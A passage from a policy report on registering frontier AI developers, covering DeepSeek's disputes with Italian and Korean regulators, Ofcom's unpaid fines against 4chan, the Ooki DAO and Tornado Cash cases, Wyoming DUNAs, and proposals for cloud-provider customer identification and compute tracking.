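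By that standard, a confidential registration duty that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would have a good chance of surviving. It would cover a handful of developers, and officials would use their names to reach them in an emergency. A duty on everyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face, which Longpre and colleagues say hosts more than 2 million, would have the same fault as California's. A duty that arises from training a model is also easier to defend than one that a person must meet before publishing it. In *Watchtower Bible v. Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down a village's rule that people register with the mayor before going door to door to promote a cause.

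The anonymous-speech objection has little force against New York's present law, since a company with $500 million in revenue is unlikely to be anonymous. It would matter more if the state asked every frontier developer for a name and address. Even if the state won in court, officials still wouldn't know who had posted an unclaimed model. They would have to ask the host, and American courts generally require some evidence of a valid claim before they order a website to identify an anonymous user. A developer could instead give its name to a third party that would release it only under set conditions (escrowed identity), but only if the developer agreed to take part.

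## DeepSeek in Italy, a developer abroad that said the law did not apply

DeepSeek publishes its models under its own name, so Italian officials knew whom to contact when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. The company is based in Hangzhou, China, and had just released R1, a reasoning model that it said matched one of OpenAI's best. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions, and the company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that European law did not apply to it.

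This was a data protection case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Nobody asked DeepSeek to register a model or report its training compute. But a developer could also tell a model registry that the law does not apply to it, and if it kept to that position, the registry would get no filing.

### The order of 30 January 2025

The Garante wrote on 28 January to Hangzhou DeepSeek and its subsidiary, Beijing DeepSeek. According to its press release from that day, *IA*, it asked what personal data the companies collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China.

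Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, records that DeepSeek also said in its reply of 29 January that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. Officials checked the next day and found that the app was gone, but the website still worked and people who already had accounts could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy. Under Article 3(2)(a), the GDPR applies to a company that does this, wherever it has its offices.

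On the same day, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found several breaches, including a privacy policy available only in English and no representative in the EU. It also opened an investigation and warned that ignoring the order could lead to fines and a criminal penalty.

The order is directed only at DeepSeek and does not require internet providers to cut off the website, although news reports called it a ban or a block. Its effect therefore depended on compliance by a company that had just denied being subject to the law.

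The order covers the DeepSeek service, meaning the app, the website and related software. It does not mention the weights of R1, which DeepSeek had already published for anyone to download. Someone in Milan who ran a copy of R1 on their own computer sent no data to DeepSeek, so there was no processing by DeepSeek to stop. The people running a model registry would want to know about such copies.

R1 would not have needed registration under either of the laws described earlier. DeepSeek built it on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's notification threshold. DeepSeek would probably also have been exempt from the AI Act's own requirement to appoint a representative (Article 54), because R1 is an open-weight model below that threshold.

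### DeepSeek's later dealings with European authorities

The Italian ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). The Garante's summary of its work, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (Garante privacy, 2026), was published on 2 July 2026 and lists the order among its most important measures of 2025. It mentions no fine, settlement or end to the ban, and the investigation does not appear to have produced a public decision since.

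DeepSeek was more forthcoming with Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM. In April 2025 the AGCM opened a case about whether the company adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent facts. According to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the AGCM got no response to its first notice, so in June it published the notice in its weekly bulletin, which legally substitutes for delivery. DeepSeek asked to see the case file in August. In September it attended a hearing, and its lawyers in Milan submitted commitments.

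AGCM (2025) made those commitments binding on 16 December and closed the case without finding a breach. DeepSeek had promised to show permanent warnings in Italian, to translate its terms of use and display them to anyone with an Italian internet address, and to work on reducing the errors. If it breaks these promises, it faces a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. The warnings were in place by the end of April 2026, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

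These promises are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's first answer to the Garante. It had said that it had not entered the Italian market, but it was now writing terms of use for Italians. The AGCM also noted that people in Italy had been able to use the website since November 2023. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, AGCM officials tried the chatbot and it still replied.

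Results were just as mixed elsewhere in Europe. Christakis and Raj report that the Greek data protection authority ordered DeepSeek on 21 May 2025 to appoint an EU representative, and that DeepSeek named a firm in Vienna a week later. Also in May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German app stores or bring its transfers of data to China into line with the GDPR. When DeepSeek did not comply, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both companies kept it in their stores.

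The demands that DeepSeek met were specific and easy to satisfy. It could hire a representative or translate its terms without changing how its service worked, whereas Berlin's request affected where it kept its users' data. Registration is closer to the easier demands, at least if the form requires only a name, an address and a few figures. A developer might resist a longer form that covered its training data and methods.

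### Reach and enforcement

A legislature can write a law that covers companies anywhere, as the EU did with the GDPR, but its officials can seize property, search offices or make arrests only on their own territory unless another state helps them. To enforce the law against a company abroad without such help, they need some leverage over it within their own territory.

Italy had little leverage over DeepSeek. The AGCM found that the company had no offices outside China, offered its chatbot for free and did not advertise in Italy. 4chan, an American message board that the British communications regulator Ofcom has repeatedly fined, was in a similar position in Britain.

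| What the state needs | What it can then do | DeepSeek in Italy | 4chan in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Seize them to pay a fine | None known | None, according to 4chan |
| Staff | Question or prosecute them | None known | None, according to 4chan |
| Customers | Cut off their access | Yes, but using a free service | Yes |
| A cooperating foreign court | Have it collect the fine | Untested | Doubtful |

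A state can also put pressure on a company's suppliers, as the United States does with its controls on remote access to chips.

These forms of leverage differ in how well they would support a registry. Fines and prosecutions can push a developer to register. Cutting off its customers may also work if the developer wants them back. If it doesn't, the authority has stopped a service without learning anything about the model.

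### Requiring a local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a domestic agent. The duty applies to companies with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won, Korean revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. The agent submits the safety reports the Act requires for systems trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and the law treats the agent's breaches as the company's own.

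The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which would matter little to a company of that size. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so enforcement of the duty is still untested.

An earlier Korean case shows what a regulator can get from a foreign developer, though it too concerned privacy. DeepSeek had no representative in South Korea in January 2025, so the country's privacy regulator contacted it by email. Christakis and Raj report that within days DeepSeek admitted it had not taken Korean law into account. It suspended downloads of its app on 15 February and had appointed a local representative by the end of the month. It then let users keep their prompts out of training, wrote a Korean privacy policy and stopped sending prompts to another Chinese company. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

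Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for why DeepSeek cooperated more readily in Korea than in Europe. The Korean regulator had a record of tough enforcement, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law also required foreign companies that had their own Korean business units to use them as representatives. And DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than that of any single European country.

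The explanation based on representatives is the weakest. DeepSeek had no Korean unit, and Korea strengthened its rule on representatives only in April, when most of the work was done. DeepSeek also began cooperating before it had any representative. The appointment resulted from that cooperation, so the case does not show that requiring a representative would persuade a developer that refuses to engage.

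The Korean regulator told DeepSeek what to correct to return to the app stores, while the Garante's order listed breaches but no steps that would end the ban. The Garante had been clearer with OpenAI in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT, gave the company 20 days to respond and lifted the ban within weeks. DeepSeek's denial that the law applied made a similar settlement harder. Christakis and Raj also allow for a simpler explanation, that a startup reported to have fewer than 200 employees could not deal with a dozen regulators at once.

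### Blocking the service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China have other agencies take "technical measures" against a service from abroad that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it.

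This requires a national system for filtering the internet, which China had built long before 2023, but it works even if the foreign company does not cooperate and has no assets or staff in China. The leading American chatbots are not officially available in mainland China, partly because of that filtering and partly because their developers do not offer them there, so it is hard to tell how much the 2023 rules have added.

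Blocking has protected China's rules but has not brought American developers into its registry. Foreign companies that want AI features in their Chinese products have tended to use a local model. Samsung, for example, used Baidu's in the Chinese version of its Galaxy S24 phones. The authorities can then reach the company that filed, but the filing covers the local model rather than the American one.

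European regulators can block websites too, though usually under stricter legal conditions. The Garante relied on DeepSeek to stop its own service, which a block would have made unnecessary.

### Fining a company that refuses to pay

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to websites with British users, wherever the operator has its offices. Ofcom first fined 4chan in October 2025, after the site failed to answer its requests for information. The fine was £20,000, due by 13 November. Of these cases, 4chan's is the closest to a refusal to register.

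Larger penalties followed in March 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* records a fine of £450,000 for failing to check users' ages, plus £500 for each day 4chan still failed to comply after 2 April. Two smaller fines brought that month's total to £520,000. City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'* reports that 4chan had not paid the earlier penalties and did not intend to comply. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied by posting an AI-generated picture of a giant hamster.

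4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because foreign sovereign immunity protects Ofcom from the suit. But the judge also made remarks unfavorable to Ofcom. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as observing that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. The judge also said that they need not enforce foreign penalties. These remarks do not bind later courts, because the judge did not need them to decide the case.

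Byrne's title comes from evidence that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave to a parliamentary committee on 20 October. Dawes said that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne, who represents 4chan, overstates this, since Dawes was describing what would happen if courts refused to help. The figures nonetheless support the broader point. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined.

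According to Griffiths, Ofcom collects a fine from a company with UK assets by getting a court judgment and sending bailiffs. If the company has no UK assets, Ofcom may need foreign police and private investigators to find the people and property behind it, and then a foreign court willing to recognise the British judgment. Ofcom can ask a court to block a website that is still breaking the Act, but not one whose only offence is an unpaid fine. Griffiths suggests Parliament change this.

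The same change would help a registry. A fine alone achieves little against a developer with no assets in the country, but the developer has more reason to pay or file if the authority can cut off its service until it does.

### Rules at home, or none

DeepSeek's public chatbot falls under China's 2023 filing rules, so Chinese regulators should already have some of the facts that a European registry would want. They could share those facts if the two governments agreed.

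But a developer's home laws can also give it a reason to refuse. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and a developer might argue that the ban covers a registry. 4chan cites the US constitutional protection of free speech, but that objection is weaker against a confidential filing than against rules on what a website may publish.

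A developer in a country with no AI rules cannot cite a conflicting AI law at home. It may be easier to reach than DeepSeek if the country has a public company register and courts that cooperate with foreign authorities. If the country has neither, the regulator has no official there to ask about the model and may not learn who owns the company. Griffiths says that some online services deliberately incorporate in places where company registers require little information.

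### When a developer would register to keep its customers

A foreign developer has good reason to register if it earns money in the country and expects to lose that income by refusing. Most companies that sell access to a model are in this position. Griffiths expects large firms to be more likely to pay fines, and they more often have British assets that Ofcom could seize. Refusal may also be less common than the 4chan dispute suggests. Byrne says Ofcom has targeted about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. Some of the others may have blocked British users.

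Developers that give their weights away have less to lose from a ban. Christakis and Raj cite an American government evaluation that found downloads of DeepSeek's models rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release, and they take this as a sign that regulation did not slow DeepSeek's spread worldwide. But the figure counts downloads of weights from Hugging Face, which the Garante's order did not cover. It shows how little a ban on a chatbot affects an open-weight model, but does not measure how well the ban worked on the chatbot.

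They also credit regulation with keeping DeepSeek's share of use low in Europe and North America. DeepSeek's estimated share was 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Competition is at least as likely an explanation, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of those three countries, while Europeans and Americans have plenty of alternatives.

An open-weight developer may still want European business customers, who are often reluctant to build on a model whose developer is in dispute with the authorities. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring businesses to use only registered models, which would give such a developer another reason to register.

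## Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash, two crypto projects pursued for not registering

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, sued Ooki DAO, alleging among other things that it had acted as a broker without registering. Ooki DAO was a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions by token votes recorded on a blockchain. Unlike DeepSeek, it had no office that officials could write to, and it had no officers or list of members. The prosecutions over another project, Tornado Cash, raised the harder question of whether programmers must register a service that they can no longer control. Both matters concern money rather than AI, but the courts had to decide who answers for an unregistered project when no company runs it.

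### How Ooki DAO replaced a company

*Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) describes how the group came to run a trading business. From June 2019 to August 2021, the company bZeroX operated trading software on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Users put up cryptocurrency as collateral, borrowed more and bet on prices. The company charged fees and held administrator keys, which let it change the code, suspend trading and move users' funds.

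In August 2021 the company's founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control of the software to the DAO. From then on, holders of the project's tokens voted on changes to the software and on spending from a shared treasury. They voted, for example, to rename the project and to compensate users who had lost money in security breaches. Trading and fees continued as before. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the new structure to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

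The CFTC settled with the company and its founders on 22 September 2022 and sued Ooki DAO the same day (Drylewski, Levi and Michael, 2022, *CFTC Settles Claims Against Founders of a Decentralized Protocol*). The founders paid $250,000 (Blockworks, *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules*).

### Serving papers through a chat box

Before the case could proceed, the CFTC had to deliver the legal papers, a step called service, but it found nobody authorised to accept them. It submitted the papers through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted them in the project's forum. Soon afterwards, someone posted in the forum acknowledging the lawsuit and discussing what to do next.

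Judge William Orrick approved this method on 3 October and at first treated the DAO as served from 22 September, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update*. Two advocacy groups, LeXpunK and the DeFi Education Fund, and two investment firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, then asked him to reconsider. They argued that a chat box message might never reach the people who voted, and that the CFTC should have found individual members to serve.

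At a hearing on 7 December, the CFTC disclosed that Bean and Kistner held tokens. Orrick accepted that the DAO already knew about the case but still wanted the CFTC to serve at least one token holder (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2023, *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization*). The CFTC served both founders, and on 20 December the judge ruled that service was complete.

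California's usual rule for groups without an agent requires the plaintiff to hand the papers to a member and mail a copy to the group's last known address. Ooki had no address, so Orrick relied on a fallback rule that allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". Courts had already allowed service by email and social media under similar rules.

An AI registry could probably reach many collectives this way, because a training run that anyone may join needs a public channel to recruit participants. But a message to the whole group does not make any one member responsible for answering it.

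### Why the court treated the DAO as an association

The four organisations also argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. Orrick answered that people had controlled this software throughout. The founders had used the administrator keys through their company, and the token holders now used them by voting.

California law defines an unincorporated association as two or more people "joined by mutual consent for common lawful purpose". The state's courts also ask whether the members act under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires treating them as one legal body. Orrick found that members consented by holding tokens, since anyone who did not want a say could sell them. Their common purpose was governing the DAO, and even members who abstained or voted against a proposal shared it.

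Andreessen Horowitz pointed to rulings that street gangs are not associations because they have no lawful purpose. Judge Orrick replied that running an exchange is lawful if the operator follows the rules. On fairness, he reasoned that the exchange was unregistered and "someone must be responsible".

The 200 contributors who pooled their computers would easily pass this test if they had agreed on a shared project and a name. It is less certain that participants in a training run like Covenant-72B would pass. They consented to take part, but Orrick relied on the token holders' power to govern, and Covenant-72B's participants had no say over the model or its data. A court might find that the organisers formed an association and that the participants were more like their suppliers.

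Orrick also had to find a connection between the DAO and the United States. He counted contacts with the whole country instead of California alone, because the statute allows defendants to be served nationwide. He found the contacts sufficient because the DAO offered its software to Americans, members had voted from the United States and the founders had promoted it there. By similar reasoning, a federal law could cover a collective with only some of its members in the country.

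### What the judgment achieved

Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, who explained that appearing would establish someone as a member and might make them liable for what the DAO had done.

Orrick called the absence a strategic decision and entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) lists three violations:

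- offering leveraged trades outside a registered exchange
- acting as a futures commission merchant, a type of broker, without registering
- failing to check customers' identities and guard against money laundering.

The law allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each, which comes to $643,542.

In a statement the next day, the CFTC (2023) emphasised the court's holding that a DAO is a "person" under commodities trading law. The holding is useful to regulators but weaker than it sounds. Because this was a default judgment, the court accepted the CFTC's factual allegations as true without any defendant having tested them. The four organisations did contest the legal definition, so Orrick heard both sides of that argument, but one district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

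The money was difficult to collect from the DAO, because its treasury was on a blockchain and token holders decided by vote how to spend it. The CFTC had a better chance of collecting from the founders, because its settlement order had found them liable, as members, for any debts arising from the DAO's violations.

The judgment also ordered Ooki DAO, its web host and its domain registrar to take down the website. The trading software remained on Ethereum, where anyone with the technical knowledge could still use it. Orrick conceded that closing the website "may be the only way" to give the ban on further violations any effect.

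The CFTC's case against Ooki DAO did not produce a registration. The CFTC could name only two members, the founders, whom it had known about from the start. The judgment permanently banned Ooki DAO from registering, which makes sense when a regulator wants an offender out of the market. The purpose of an AI registry is to collect information about models, so a developer that failed to file should still have to file after paying a fine.

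### Can one member owe the whole fine?

A group's members may care more about their own money than the group's. In its 2022 settlement order, quoted in Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, the CFTC reasoned that people join the group when they vote their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from this theory. For service of process, Orrick defined membership more broadly, including people who held tokens but never voted.

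Private lawsuits dealt more fully with what members might owe. In November 2021 a thief used a phishing email to steal keys from one of the project's developers and took about $55 million in cryptocurrency. Users who had lost about $1.7 million of it sued for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a federal judge in San Diego ruled on 27 March 2023 that they had plausibly described a general partnership, the form the law assigns to people who run a business together for profit without choosing another. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. The judge let the case continue against the founders and two investment firms that held tokens.

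*Samuels v. Lido DAO* also concerned a failure to register. Lido lets people earn rewards by committing their cryptocurrency to the upkeep of Ethereum. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and argued that Lido should have registered them as securities. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court as Orrick, allowed the claim to proceed against Lido as a general partnership and against Dragonfly, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, three investors that had allegedly helped to run it. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had argued in the Ooki case that a DAO was not an association. Chhabria dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not describe enough involvement.

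Both courts ruled before trial, and decided only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claims. The *Sarcuni* court relied mainly on the voting rights that came with the tokens, while the *Lido* court looked at who had taken part in running the organisation. A registry would do better to follow *Lido*, because people who helped run a project are more likely to know how it trained its model.

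Partnership liability would be severe for a large group. If a court fined the 200 contributors $1 million, the authority could make any partner it found pay the full amount, rather than an equal share of $5,000. That partner could try to recover the rest from the others, some of whom might be anonymous. This risk gives members a reason to make sure that somebody files, but also a reason to hide, as Ooki DAO's members apparently did.

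A volunteer group has a good defence against being treated as a partnership, because a partnership is a business run for profit. People who train a model for research and give it away are probably not partners, and California law shields members of a nonprofit association from its debts unless they are liable for some other reason. Participants who expect payment in tokens are in a weaker position, especially if they also share in the project's earnings.

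### Wyoming's legal form for leaderless groups

A group can avoid the uncertainty by choosing a legal form before a court assigns one. Wyoming has offered DAOs a version of the limited liability company since 2021. Founders must file formation documents and keep a registered agent in the state, so officials always have someone to serve with legal papers. Many DAOs wanted a form with less paperwork and no obvious managers.

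Wyoming responded with the Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, in force since 1 July 2024. An association under the Act, usually called a DUNA, needs at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. It is a legal person separate from its members. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and its members do not owe its debts merely because they belong to it. It can make decisions through votes on a blockchain.

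A DUNA can run a business and earn money, but it must put the proceeds towards its nonprofit purpose. It cannot distribute profits to its members, though it can pay them reasonable compensation for their work.

The 200 contributors could form a DUNA, which would let them rent chips together, hold donations and pay an accountant. A lawsuit against the group would not automatically threaten each member's savings. Covenant-72B might have had too few known contributors to qualify, since its organisers could count only about 70 identities.

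The main drawback of a DUNA is administration. It may owe tax, and somebody has to prepare the returns. Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange that runs on software, voted to adopt this legal form in September 2025 and set aside about $16.5 million in tokens, largely for taxes and legal costs. Few volunteer projects could afford anything similar, though their tax bills would be much smaller. Some groups will object to the form on principle, because it gives regulators a clear defendant. Members abroad cannot be sure that their own courts will respect Wyoming's limit on liability.

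A DUNA can exist without filing anything with the state, its members can remain pseudonymous, and naming an agent to receive legal papers is optional. It might therefore have neither the registered address nor the official number that McKernon and colleagues called for. A DUNA that applied for a federal tax number would have to name an individual as its responsible party, so the tax authority might know whom to contact even if the AI registry did not.

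An AI law could fix this by limiting members' liability only if the group appoints an agent and keeps training records. Members would then have a reason to register. Without these conditions, a group could get limited liability by giving the registry only a name.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

Ooki's token holders could have voted to suspend trading, but nobody could suspend the central part of Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one.

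The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Tornado Cash's developers could change them at first, but in May 2020 they held an online ceremony with more than 1,000 volunteers that permanently removed anyone's ability to alter or delete the pools.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, saying that criminals had used the service to launder money, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions barred Americans from using the software, although there was no company whose bank account the Treasury could freeze.

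Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over the sanctions, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law let the Treasury block the property of foreign persons, but the court held that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or exclude others from using them. It left any change in the law to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

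In *Van Loon*, the court decided only what counts as property under a sanctions law, though the case is sometimes cited as if it put decentralized software beyond regulation. The court did not decide whether the software's developers had duties, and prosecutors in two countries believed they did.

### The cases against Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's developers, two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges rejected the argument that the software acted on its own, because Pertsev and the other developers had chosen to build it that way. He left prison in February 2025, with an electronic tag, to prepare an appeal.

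Hu and Rong cite the case because the code kept running anyway, but Pertsev was convicted of money laundering, so the case is only weak evidence about registration. He could have described the software to a regulator as easily after the ceremony as before it.

Registration was part of the American case against another developer, Roman Storm. In August 2023 prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. A business can violate the statute behind the licensing charge by failing to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), or by knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds, even if it has registered.

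Prosecutors originally made two claims, one about registration and one about criminal proceeds. In May 2025, after the Justice Department had told them to bring fewer cases over regulatory violations, they dropped the registration claim. On 6 August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm on the charge based on criminal proceeds, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges, so prosecutors could try them again. In September, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

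The jury did not have to decide whether Storm should have registered, so the case gives little support to the idea that the author of a program must register it. News reports often describe the verdict as a conviction for operating without a licence, which is what the name of the offence suggests.

### Must an author without control register?

Storm's defence argued that transmitting money means taking control of it and passing it on. Tornado Cash's users kept control of their own deposits, and after the ceremony the developers could neither stop nor reverse a transfer. FinCEN's 2019 guidance also treated people who provide an anonymizing service as money transmitters, but not people who supply anonymizing software.

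Prosecutors replied that Storm had done far more than write code, because he and the other founders ran a website that most customers used to access the pools, promoted the service and stood to profit from its token. The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, refused to dismiss the case in September 2024, holding that the criminal statute covers transferring funds by any means and does not require control over them.

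The defence is more persuasive about the pools, which nobody could change, than about the business around them, since the founders could have changed or closed the website. A duty to register would make sense for the people who ran the website, even if nobody could register for the pools.

Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, is easier to classify because its operator, Roman Sterlingov, took customers' money and sent it on. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Investigators can therefore sometimes identify someone who runs a service under a pseudonym, though in this case they had years of payment records.

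The Justice Department has since moved closer to the defence's view. In August 2025 a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said the department would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralized software whose developers have no custody or control of users' assets.

Congress has considered making that protection permanent. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would prevent regulators from treating developers as money transmitters if they cannot control users' funds. The House included it in the CLARITY Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill it passed in July 2025. Another House proposal, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would narrow the criminal offence to people who control other people's money. Supporters say programmers can't meet duties designed for banks. Opponents worry that a criminal service could escape the law by giving up its keys.

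The CLARITY Act stalled in the Senate on 15 September 2026. A motion to advance it needed 60 votes and failed 49 to 50, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Developers still depend largely on the Justice Department's policy, which a later administration could reverse.

### What carries over to AI models

The argument about control should matter little in AI registration, because a developer that has given up control of a model's weights can still report how it trained the model. A registered money transmitter has to check its customers and report suspicious payments for as long as it operates, which someone who has given up control of the software cannot do. If legislators copied the crypto bills and exempted every developer without control, they would exempt anyone who published weights for download.

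Officials acted against Ooki and Tornado Cash while both were still operating and users were still paying fees. Timing matters more with AI models, because the developer may have no service to close and no income to seize after a training run ends.

| | Who can change it | Where the money goes | What an order could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ooki's trading software | Token holders, by vote | Users pay fees into a treasury | The website, and trading if members voted to suspend it |
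| Tornado Cash's pools | Nobody | Users may pay others to process withdrawals | The website, but not the pools |
| A training run | The coordinator, if there is one | Contributors or sponsors pay for chips and power | The run itself |
| Published weights | Anyone, on their own copy | Possibly nowhere | Downloads from a cooperative host |

The CFTC took about eight and a half months to win a judgment after filing its complaint, even though nobody defended the case. Covenant-72B's main training run took three months. A regulator moving at the CFTC's speed would have won its case long after the contributors had disconnected their machines. A registration duty for collectives therefore needs to begin before training or early in it, as New York's and the EU's duties do, and officials need a quick way to act on a missed filing.

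While it is under way, though, a large training run is easier to notice than trading software. Tornado Cash's developers could write their code on ordinary laptops. A group that trains a model at New York's threshold has to pay for roughly $140 million of computing, and somebody has to recruit the people who supply it. Splitting that cost equally among 200 contributors would bring it to about $700,000 each, which might not attract attention by itself. A sponsor who pays participants in tokens is easier to find, because one party decides who gets paid.

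The Ooki case gives a registry a practical way to contact a group that has no address, and a legal basis for holding that group responsible. Both depend on people acting together under a name, as they do in most organised training runs. Neither would help with a lone developer who uploads a model and never reads messages.

Winning a case in court would not necessarily produce an accurate registration either. A token holder might know nothing about the training data, just as most of Ooki's voters probably knew little about futures law. If an AI law held every token holder responsible, officials could fine more people, but few of those people could complete the registration form. A better law would start with whoever organised the training run and hold other members liable only if they had helped to direct it.

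## Proposals to register chips, data centres and hosts instead of developers

A law aimed at the organiser of a training run is little use if officials can't find the organiser, so several proposals put the duty on the developer's suppliers instead. Training a large model takes many chips, which the developer has to buy from one of a few manufacturers or rent from a company with an office and a bank account. Most developers who publish weights also rely on a hosting site. These suppliers are easy to identify, but each can report only what it knows about the developer.

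| Proposal | Who files | What the filer knows | Hard cases it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | The cloud company | Who pays, which chips and for how long | Pseudonymous or foreign developers who rent chips, and members of a collective one at a time |
| Chip registry | The seller and each later owner | Who owns which chips, and perhaps where they are | Anyone who owns chips in a participating country |
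| Cluster registration | The owner of the machines | Their location and size | The same, if the machines are above the threshold |
| US remote-access rule | The company supplying the chips, which applies for a licence | Where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing it gets | Foreign companies |
| Duties on hosts | The hosting site | The account, the files and the downloads | Developers who publish under a pseudonym |

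### Customer identification by cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies renting out computing power check who their customers are, as banks must. According to Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, these companies would have had to track all their customers' identities, verify those of foreign customers, and report certain transactions involving large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) adds that the duty to check identities would have extended to foreign resellers and covered beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not yet enacted in March 2025. The department does not appear to have adopted it since.

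The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would do much less. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). These reports might produce useful tips, but a registry needs to cover every large customer, including those nobody suspects.

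Cloud companies already record much of the relevant information for billing and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists chip type, hours of use, network connections and power draw. An official can turn chip-hours into a rough ceiling on training compute. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip completes 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so reaching the European notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. The paper describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

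Software can also help distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate simulation. The same paper reports that classifiers using power, network and chip activity identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers trying to disguise what they were doing.

Customer identification would work best on a developer who rents all the chips from one cloud company and then publishes under a pseudonym. The company would know who had spent $14 million this way, even if the public did not. But the 2024 proposal would have verified only foreign customers, so the company might have had only an unverified name for an American developer. Customer identification can reach a foreign developer only if the developer rents from a company that the law covers, so it would miss one that trains in its own data centre at home.

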